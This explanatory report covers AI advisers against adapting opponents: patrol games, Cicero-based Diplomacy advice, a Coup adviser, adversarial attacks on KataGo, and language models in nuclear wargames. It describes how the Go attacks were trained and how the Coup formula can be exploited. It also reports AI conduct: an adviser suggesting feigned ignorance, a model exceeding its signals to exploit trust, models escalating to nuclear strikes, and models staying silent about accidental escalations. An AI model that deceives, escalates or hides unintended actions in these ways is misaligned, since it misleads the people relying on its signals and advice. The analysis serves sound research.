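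An attacker who finds the airport too well guarded may choose another target. Taylor and colleagues count this as a success for ARMOR, whose job is to protect one airport. It would not be a success for a government responsible for every airport, or for a park warden whose poachers had moved a few kilometres. Moving costs a poacher little, since a snare costs between 50 cents and $2, according to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018).

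Parks should be a better place to study the question because poaching is frequent and rangers keep records. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) studies deterrence using data from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls for 2010 to 2016. It uses more than 230,000 GPS readings to work out how far rangers walked in each one-kilometre square, and compares this with the illegal activity they detected, over periods of a month, three months and a year.

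Patrol records are hard to interpret because patrols affect both the amount of poaching and the chance of finding it. Suppose a square contains 10 snares a month and rangers find 30% of them. If more patrols scare off a third of the poachers and raise the share found to 50%, the monthly count goes from 3 to about 3.3. Poaching seems to have risen slightly, though it has fallen by a third. Patrols can also seem to have deterred poachers who have only moved to a square that nobody patrols, where their snares go unrecorded. Other witnesses rarely correct these errors because, as *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* points out, the victims are animals and can't report the crime.

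In some later work, the PAWS developers try to influence poachers directly. A conservation drone can flash a light to warn a poacher that someone is watching. Perrault and colleagues describe a plan in which the drone always flashes when a ranger is near and sometimes bluffs when none is. Suppose a ranger is near 30% of the time, and poachers flee if they think the chance of this is at least 50%. The drone can then bluff up to 43% of the time when no ranger is near. If it bluffs more often, the chance that a flash means a ranger is near falls below 50%, and poachers ignore it. The plan did well in simulations, which assumed that drones never miss a poacher.

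### Models of attackers who make mistakes

The first versions of PAWS used a model of poachers much like PROTECT's model of terrorists. It estimated each square's appeal to a poacher as a weighted sum of features such as animal density and patrol effort. Perrault and colleagues say this was only partly successful on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers had found poaching in very few squares, and a square where they found nothing might still contain a snare. Later versions predicted better by combining several classifiers, each trained for a different level of patrol effort. Those classifiers predict what rangers will find but don't model why poachers choose a place, so they may be less reliable when patrols differ greatly from those in the records.

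Laboratory experiments show most clearly how people respond to known odds. An and colleagues report one in which players chose which of eight targets to attack while three guards protected them. The players saw the exact probability that each target had a guard, and won or lost 10 cents a point. Forty people played each of seven versions. In all seven, schedules based on quantal response gave the defender a better average result than schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

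Taylor and colleagues describe similar experiments for ARMOR, in which pirates guarding treasure stood in for police guarding terminals. The experiments also varied how much players could see of the defence, from nothing to the exact odds, and ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition. But the players had only a little money at stake, and Taylor and colleagues warn that test subjects come from a different population than real attackers. A terrorist who can spend months watching a port might make fewer mistakes than the players did, or might care about things that the payoff table leaves out.

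## How does AI advice fare against people in strategy games?

Researchers who study patrols rarely see how attackers react. Strategy games record every move, and sometimes every message, so an opponent's reactions are easier to look for.

The board game Diplomacy suits the question well because a good adviser has to predict players who are also trying to predict its user, and whose alliances may change from turn to turn. Seven players control European powers just before the First World War and compete for supply centres, the spaces that count as points. Because the powers start out roughly equal, players need allies to get ahead, but each wants to win alone, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. Each turn, the players negotiate privately, write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once, so nobody can wait to see what the others do.

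### Advice from Cicero

Cicero is an AI system from Meta that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned it into an adviser called PHOLUS, which shows a human player Cicero's chosen moves and messages as suggestions. They ran 12 games with 41 players, some veterans and some who had never played. Each turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

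| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Acceptance is only a rough measure of influence. It can understate influence, because players often sent a reworded version of a suggested message, which did not count as accepting it. It can also overstate influence. Novices' plans already matched 80% of the suggested moves at the start of a turn and matched them less closely by the end, so agreement doesn't show that the adviser persuaded anyone.

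To estimate how advice affects results, Gu and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts how many supply centres a player gains or loses in a turn, controlling for the power played, the player's experience and the number of turns so far. Having no advice had a coefficient of about −0.05 centres. Players did best with both kinds of advice, somewhat well with move advice alone, and worse with message advice alone. Taken at face value, −0.05 centres a turn adds up to −0.7 over 14 turns.

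Advice probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. The paper gives no standard errors or confidence intervals for these estimates. About a quarter of the 1,070 player turns should have had no advice. If a player's gain typically varies by 0.7 of a centre from turn to turn, which is only a guess, the standard error on the difference between those turns and the rest would be about 0.05, as large as the estimate. The regression method also pulls coefficients toward zero, so the real effect could be larger than the estimate.

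The novices' survival is more striking. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, although three or four of the seven players in a game usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Five games is a small sample, though, and no novices played whole games without help for comparison.

### Could the opponents adapt?

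Gu and colleagues do not report whether players knew which opponents had advice. The settings changed at random every turn, so players could hardly have known who had advice at a given moment.

Even if opponents did adapt, the analysis could not detect it, because it relates each turn's advice only to the gain or loss in that same turn. Suppose advice wins Austria a centre on turn 3. Russia learns to expect such moves and takes the centre back on turn 5, when Austria happens to have no advice. The regression would attribute the gain to the advice and the loss to its absence. Adaptation could therefore make the advice look better than it was. Keeping each player's advice setting fixed for a whole game, and telling opponents about it in half of the games, would come closer to measuring how they react.

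Cicero also filled the two to five seats in each game that had no human player, and it won eight of the 12 games. Many of the user's opponents therefore ran the same model as the adviser, much as an adversary with its own copy would. Gu and colleagues do not compare how well the advice worked against these opponents and against people, which would be useful to know.

Some veterans found the suggested moves short-sighted in complex positions because they didn't account for how allies interact. PHOLUS could recommend attacking a power the player had just proposed an alliance with. In one game, Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS suggested feigning ignorance. Italy's player ignored this, asked Turkey for support instead, and kept Warsaw.

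### People who know a machine is playing

In an earlier set of 24 games, Cicero played for itself. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) told the human players beforehand that they would face a machine and asked them to guess which opponents it controlled. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have been expected to win about 14 if all the players were equally skilled.

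The players' guesses improved during play. Their average F-score, which combines how many machines they found with how often their accusations were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Players who had played with Cicero before did better than first-timers, who finished at 0.77.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Most opponents were machines, so a player who called every opponent a machine would have scored about 0.8, if the score measures how well players identified machines. Returning players may have recognised Cicero's style, or they may only have remembered how many seats it usually filled. Only recognising its style would help an adversary predict an adviser.

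People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of opponent gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller ratio but still a clear difference. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to Cicero more freely because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

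People also trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other, suspecting 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to change a person's planned move, while people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with each other. A user who forwards an adviser's messages word for word might meet the same distrust if opponents recognise that an AI wrote them.

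Cicero won despite the distrust, probably because its strength lies in tactics. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most successful form of communication gained only about 0.2 of a centre over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. People can also know that a machine is playing without knowing its strategy, and a three-hour game with ten-minute turns gives them little time to work it out.

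### An adviser for a bluffing game

In the card game Coup, each player starts with two face-down cards from a 15-card deck with three copies of each of five roles. Players may claim any role, truthfully or not, to use its powers. Anyone can challenge a claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) describes an adviser that estimates the probability that a claim is true and recommends a challenge if that probability falls below a threshold.

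If a successful challenge gains *G* and a mistaken one loses *L*, challenging is worthwhile on average when the probability that the claim is true is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). CoupVisor's usual threshold of 0.25 implies that a mistaken challenge loses three times as much as a successful one gains.

Huynh tested the adviser CoupVisor in 500 simulated games against opponents that followed fixed scripts. Its F-score for challenges was 0.564 when the opponents were mostly aggressive but only 0.283 when they were mostly honest, because honest players bluff less often. Huynh concludes that such a score means little unless readers know the mix of opponents. Across both groups, CoupVisor made the better choice 57% of the time, while a rule of never challenging did so 82% of the time. Among 2,670 challenged claims, CoupVisor recommended challenging 942 that were true and did not recommend challenging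 96 that were false.

Huynh warns against concluding that challenges are useless, since most claims in the simulator were true. The 82% also applies only to opponents who don't react, because the scripted players couldn't notice that a user never challenges. Real players could notice this and would presumably start to bluff more.

An opponent who has read the adviser's published formula could exploit it. The formula gives 70% of the weight to the chance that a random hand contains the claimed role and 30% to evidence from the game. If a player still has two cards and no copy of the role lies face up, the first part alone contributes 0.7 × 0.371 = 0.26. In a four-player game on the default setting, with nobody holding seven or more coins, this already exceeds the usual threshold of 0.25, so the adviser never recommends a challenge, however suspicious the player's record. The opponent can then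 bluff without being challenged by any user who follows the advice. Huynh's test results come from earlier settings, so they don't measure this weakness.

Huynh acknowledges that opponents can exploit any fixed rule of this kind and proposes a randomised replacement based on Thompson sampling. The adviser would keep a range of plausible values for how often each type of claim is true, draw one at random for each decision, and recommend a challenge if that value justified it. This would make the advice harder to predict at first. But the range narrows as evidence accumulates, so the adviser would become predictable again, unlike an equilibrium mix, which stays random throughout the game. Huynh has not yet tested the proposal, or CoupVisor itself, with human players.

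### Beating a superhuman Go program

The opponents in these studies had little chance to study the machine. Wang, Gleave and colleagues gave an attacker that chance in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a public program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing itself and is far stronger than any human.

The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's internals. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with that network rather than assuming KataGo would choose moves the way the attacker did. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

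The first successful attack caused KataGo to end the game too soon. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a simple rule, then trained a new attacker. The new one got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo failed to detect that the ring was in danger.

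Training this ring attack, which Wang and colleagues call cyclic, took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting well above human level, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72%. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. It exploits one blind spot in KataGo and is otherwise a poor player, so KataGo's record against strong opponents did not reveal this weakness.

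Keeping the program private would not have been enough to protect it. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, though less reliably, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

### Later defences

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training from December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

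| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, second attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

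In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Training on ring positions did not prevent this.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won 4% when its victim searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the 65% win rate in the table fell to 27% when the victim searched 65,536 positions. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines a transformer with KataGo's type of design. This network substantially reduces the success of the existing ring attack, which had averaged 70%, but Tseng and colleagues note that it is still vulnerable to some ring positions.

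During the nine rounds, finding each new attack took about 18 times as much computing as learning to resist it. But a program whose training has ended is like the leader in a Stackelberg game, since the attacker can study it for as long as necessary and needs to find only one weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest either training the defender against a much wider range of attacks or letting it keep learning while attackers probe it.

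In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by more ordinary means, losing the first game of a match and winning the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. After the first defeat, Shin chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). The match provides little evidence about whether the ring attack still works, but it shows a person changing plans to suit a particular program after one game.

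Unlike these Go programs, an adviser has a user who can refuse a bad move. That could be a safeguard against the ring attack, because Tseng and colleagues found that people can easily teach novices to defend against it. But when an opponent has set up a position that the program misjudges, the user would have to overrule a program that is almost always right.

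## Do language models in wargames anticipate the adversary's reaction?

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players decide for opposing sides, and an umpire or a set of rules determines the outcome. Panda and Reddie, in War on the Rocks, describe wargaming as "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions". A good game can bring out moves and misunderstandings that planners had overlooked. *Play to prevent* (European Leadership Network, 2025) reports that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. But a game cannot show how likely such a war is. Nobody dies in a game, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that games bias players strongly toward action.

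Language models take three roles in these games: they play a side and try to win, try to behave as a particular enemy would, or advise the people who make the decisions. A model that does well in one role may do badly in another. For example, a strong player may imitate the Russian government poorly. Still, a model that plays a side has to anticipate its opponent, so its games can show whether it is capable of the reasoning needed to give advice that accounts for an adversary's response.

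In early experiments, language models played the sides in simulated conflicts. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days and found all five prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Newer models have since replaced all those tested in the two studies.

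### Two leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne's experiment, published in February 2026, provides the most detailed record of models trying to predict each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, with no human participants. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

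On every turn, each model went through the same sequence:

1. **Reflection.** It judged the opponent's honesty and resolve, and its own skill at forecasting. It also had to say how well the opponent predicted its moves and judged its credibility.
2. **Forecast.** It named the action it expected from the opponent and how confident it was.
3. **Signal.** It announced an intended action in public and could attach a threat.
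4. **Action.** It privately chose what to do, which could differ from the signal, and explained how the choice fitted the forecast.

Both sides moved at once, so neither could wait to see what the other did. They chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 and hid the scores from the models.

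| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts 200 or more points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Actions well above the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Actions well below the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

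### How good were the forecasts?

Payne calls the models generally accurate predictors, but the scale makes this hard to judge. All 11 conventional options lie between 3 and 100, so a model that expected limited sanctions (20) and met a ground advance (70) would still be within 50 points. Near the top of the scale, confusing two neighbouring options can produce an error of 150. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts also come from its game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond talk of nuclear weapons. Payne doesn't compare the models with a simple benchmark, such as a forecaster who always expects the opponent to repeat its last move.

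On average, GPT-5.2's predictions of opponents' behavior were 43 points too mild, while Gemini's were 55 points too harsh. Claude's errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

The worst forecasts came when an opponent changed its behavior. Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines, where its average action rose from 78 points to 200. In one of these games, it had held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, Gemini cited this restraint and forecast an all-out conventional effort (100). GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), which a random accident built into the game turned into strategic nuclear war (1,000).

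Gemini had made the convoy adviser's mistake of relying on a record from conditions that no longer held. A player that is behind with one turn left has much less reason for restraint than it had on turn 5.

### Signals that did not match actions

When Claude's actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went beyond what it had signaled, and above 500, 60% did. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. Some of the pattern would appear without any strategy, because grouping turns by the size of the action puts most of the actions that went beyond their signals in the higher groups.

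The opponents' failure to adjust is more informative. Payne reports that Claude's opponents did not adapt, even though each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns.

It is less clear how much a false signal could achieve. One of Payne's appendices describes signals as communication within a turn, but another says the opponent saw them only on the following turn. If the second account is right, a signal could not mislead anyone about the action it accompanied, though it could still affect the sender's reputation. In any case, GPT-5.2 did not signal falsely when it launched the nuclear strikes on turn 19, since it announced the same option it chose.

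### Threats and what followed them

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 conditional threats, in the form "if you do this, I will do that". On the next turn, the opponent de-escalated after 77 of them (27%) and "maintained or escalated" after the other 208.

These numbers support a weaker conclusion than Payne's because he groups opponents who stayed at the same level of escalation with those who escalated further. A threat meant to deter works if the opponent does not do what the threat forbids. But if one side warns against a nuclear launch and the other continues its ground war but launches no nuclear weapons, Payne counts the threat as a failure. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often did not follow through, so the result mainly describes how opponents responded to one unconvincing player. Payne does not report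 how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

The rules rewarded escalation too. Each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap in scores, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that accounted for this and predicted that its opponent would stand firm had good reason to escalate further. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The models may have failed to consider how an opponent might respond to a concession, or they may have correctly inferred that conceding would lose them territory.

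The game's accidents are a clearer example. Forty-six times, the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and told only that model. The prompt suggested that the model consider telling its opponent, but no model explained that an escalation was unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Opponents might not have believed an explanation, since an attacker could say the same thing, but the models would have lost little by trying.

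### Did it help to consider the opponent's view?

Payne's games cannot settle this, because there were no games for comparison without the reflection step, in which the models answered questions about how the opponent saw them.

The limited evidence is mixed. The models that forecast more accurately also won more games against other models, with Claude winning eight of 12, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four. But this compares only three models, and Claude, the best forecaster, lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2.

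Payne found that the models' awareness of the adversary's reaction did not consistently change what they did. In an open-ended game, GPT-5.2 correctly wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but continued to show restraint. In another game, Gemini correctly observed that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strategic strike, but then forecast only a nuclear threat and lost to a strategic nuclear war.

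The models also reasoned about their opponents' beliefs because they were prompted to. An adviser might not consider the adversary's view without such a prompt.

### A language model as Russia

Armed forces have a more immediate use for AI opponents in training games, where the AI has to be a believable enemy. In October 2026, Harper reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that American Marines and other service members would play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

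In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested how believably a language model could simulate Russia in a wargame (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort. In each of five turns, the NATO side agreed on its moves by majority, and the model responded with one national decision. Its prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and penalised risky escalation. A gamemaster checked the model's moves only for obvious errors.

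In some ways the model reacted in detail. When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. Participants and outside experts found the mixture of legal claims and deniable operations realistic.

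Yet some participants felt that the model increased the pressure whatever NATO did. Wolfe reports that its behavior sometimes seemed "pre-determined rather than responsive". The prompt contained rules for reacting, but the adjustments were too small to produce meaningfully different behavior from turn to turn. For example, the rules raised the defence ministry's weight by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's by 0.1 if diplomatic protests grew.

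Four outside experts on Russia reviewed the moves afterwards and found the model too logical and measured. They noted that real Russian leaders swing between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action. The model never made a direct nuclear threat. It also got facts wrong, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. Wolfe traces much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's personality. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) doubts that better imitation would be enough, because even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how odd people are.

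The participants' impression comes from a single game, in which they saw only the reactions to their own moves. To find out whether the pressure was really fixed, someone would have to replay the crisis with a different NATO response. The game also had no human team playing Russia for comparison.

### What an unresponsive enemy does to a test

Suppose developers test two advisers for the convoy against a simulated ambusher who keeps to the old habit whatever the convoy does. "Always north" scores 7 and the 4/9 mix scores 4.44, so the developers pick "always north", which fails once a real ambusher notices the lorries' route. The test ranked the advisers in the wrong order because the simulated ambusher could not react to the convoy's route, and that reaction is what makes always going north dangerous.

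A simulated enemy that stays aggressive whatever the user does causes a different error. In the border game, an adviser trained or tested against a rival that mobilises every night would learn that restraint never works, although the real rival would stand down if the user visibly committed to restraint. If a simulated Russia raises the pressure after every NATO move, the simulation can't show the value of a well-judged warning or concession.

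Other simulations have had the same fault. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames with language models in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened in the game. They suspect the models were reproducing the historical record. A simulated enemy that does this may look realistic to a historian, because each of its moves has a precedent, but still be useless for finding out how an enemy would react to something new.

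Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame built on language models should inform planning, doctrine or policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. For now, Matlin would use such games to expose failures in models that influence decisions. Even for this narrower use, a game needs an adversary that responds if it is meant to expose a model's failure to anticipate responses.

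### How much depends on the set-up?

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the models in their crisis game to escalate as Payne's had. The models played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in an old border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When Red received additional tactical nuclear weapons, they again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

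This suggests that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than from the models, but each version had only a few runs. The players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's had to choose from a menu, and League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the two effects.

Payne's scenarios fit their explanation. In one, both players read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another included a warning that defeat meant the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading such text may be following instructions.

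The same doubt applies to advice. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark has models recommend a course of action to a named state in a nuclear crisis. In otherwise identical situations, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

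Some of this variation may be sensible, since a good adviser should give different states different advice. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. It is harder to defend advice that changes with the language of the reasoning.

Each scenario in the benchmark ends when the model picks one of a few options. No adversary reacts, so the benchmark can't test whether the model predicts reactions correctly. The options also leave out private signals and requests for more information, which are among the main ways to influence an adversary or learn about one.

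Reports of how readily models use nuclear weapons can seem contradictory because researchers count different things. Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, while Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers. But each game contains many decisions. Payne's whole tournament had roughly 650, and only 28 actions taken before the last turn of a game were at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. The two results are therefore closer than they first appear, although an adviser that recommended a nuclear strike in one out of 50 decisions would still be alarming.

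More runs would reduce the effect of chance but, as League and Dawson point out, would not remove a model's own bias. A thousand games with one model would measure its tendencies very precisely but would not show whether any person shares them. Newer models probably forecast better, and Payne's error rates are already out of date. But a stronger model would not fix a game whose rules reward escalation, or one that lacks a comparison condition in which the model does not reflect.

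### Comparing models with people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had played the same roles in four simulations on American university courses. Three simulations were about international tensions and one was about a wildfire. In each round, each group of students chose one economic, one security and one political action for its country or organisation.

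In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round of the three geopolitical games, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. By then the models predicted the students' choices hardly better than chance, since picking at random from the three to six options for each choice would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

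The experiment did not test whether models can follow a conflict once the players start to react to each other. The students saw and discussed the results of the first round before they made their second choices. The models received a single prompt to fill in both rounds for every actor and were never shown what the students had done, so they could respond only to moves they had generated themselves. The answer format also listed one actor's choices for both rounds before the next actor's first-round choices.

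Solopova and colleagues also found little adversarial reasoning in the explanations, which mostly stressed stability and cooperation. This contrasts with Payne's games, where every turn's prompt included a question about the opponent. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the most common label in Solopova's study, applied to about a third of the explanations, covers deterring an adversary as well as avoiding escalation. The students are also a weak standard for expert judgment, so agreement with them shows only that a model behaves like a student.

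### Asking a model to think about the response

Elbaum and Panter came closest to testing whether an instruction to consider the adversary changes a model's choices. They reused the 2024 game, had one small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight nations, and ran each version ten times. In one version, the model first had to write private thoughts about pursuing its objectives while reducing "unintended and undesired adversary responses". In another, it had to write about strategies for de-escalation.

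| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Think about adversary responses | 4.61 | −28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |
| Original prompt, less randomness | 3.96 | −38% |
| Original prompt, almost no randomness | 3.33 | −48% |

Prompting the model to consider the adversary's response was associated with less escalation, but Elbaum and Panter report statistical significance only for the de-escalation prompt and the reduction in randomness. Even if the adversary prompt did have an effect, the last two rows make it hard to attribute that effect to foresight. Lowering the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words reduced escalation more than the adversary prompt did, and that change involves no reasoning about the adversary.

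The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. A nation that surrendered at once would have scored very well. Less escalation is often desirable, but an adviser that anticipates the adversary well should sometimes recommend standing firm because it expects the adversary to back down. To show that the prompt improved the model's foresight, researchers would have to ask the model what response it expected and check whether the adversary responded that way.

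### Advice that the other side knows about

No published experiment appears to have a language model advise people in a wargame while the other side knows about the advice or can see it. Existing experiments with advisers study how people work with the software. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes one of the closest, a naval game in which two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence, suggest how many aircraft to send to each region, and the player has 30 seconds to decide. The experiment concerns how people assign blame when things go wrong, not how an enemy responds to the advisers.

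Government bodies have begun to run games of this kind too. Smith and VanderVeen's *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* describes wargames by the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel in which participants use AI assistants to help with intelligence work and decisions. The same system also uses language models to simulate some of the other characters. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that a NATO experiment on 28 November 2025 tested whether teams of people and AI were viable in wargames at all.

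The closest work on what the adversary knows is *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It concludes that information about a rival's AI capabilities will influence how states manage escalation, and that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms can make escalation more likely in some circumstances. These findings concern whether a rival has AI and how good it is. An opponent who could read the recommendations, or run a copy of the model that produced them, would know far more, and nobody seems to have given a human team that advantage and recorded what the team did.

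## How could an adviser be trained to account for its own effect?

Records of past conflicts rarely show how an adversary reacts to an adviser, because most predate the adviser. Training therefore has to generate these reactions, usually with a simulated adversary that learns.

### A training loop

Researchers have built most of the following steps separately, but no published system appears to combine them all to train an adviser:

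1. The adviser sets a probability for each possible recommendation, instead of naming a single best move.
2. A model of the user receives a recommendation drawn with those probabilities, and follows or overrules it at a realistic rate.
3. A simulated adversary, with a stated level of access to the advice, learns to respond.
4. The adviser receives the user's payoff after that response, and adjusts its probabilities.

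The payoff has to come after the response, because an adviser scored while the ambusher still keeps its old habit will choose "always north".

The model of the user can greatly change the best advice. For the commander who accepts every recommendation to go north but overrules half of those to go south, the loop's best rule is to recommend south every day. The convoy then goes north half the time and secures 4 on average, compared with 2.22 when the adviser recommended the 4/9 mix. The commander might behave differently after noticing that the advice never changes, so the model of the user has to learn too. Acceptance also varies between users, as it did between novices and veterans in the Diplomacy experiment.

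What the simulated adversary can observe determines what the adviser learns. If the simulated ambusher can't observe the convoy's route, the adviser learns to send it north every day. If the ambusher can learn the odds of each route, the adviser learns the 4/9 mix. If the ambusher also sees each morning's draw, every mix earns 0 and the adviser learns nothing. It is therefore a mistake to make the simulated adversary as powerful as possible.

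The result also depends on whether the adversary finishes learning before the adviser changes its rule. In the border game, if both sides adjust a little at a time, the user patrols more and more and the rival mobilises. If the adviser tries a rule, waits for the rival to settle on a response and then compares payoffs, it finds the better commitment, which is to patrol on slightly under half of all nights.

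Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers who know the adversary's reactions well enough to simulate them can run this loop as often as they like without acting in the real world. If developers must estimate the reactions from data, errors in the estimate carry over into the advice. They can train a simulated adversary from scratch, fit a model to records of the real one, or model how the adversary learns so that the adviser can influence what the adversary learns next.

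### Self-play and growing populations

In self-play, the adviser and a simulated adversary start with simple strategies and improve by playing each other. Developers need the rules and the payoffs but no data about the real adversary. Self-play has the best record in large games. For example, the Go program KataGo reached superhuman strength mainly through self-play.

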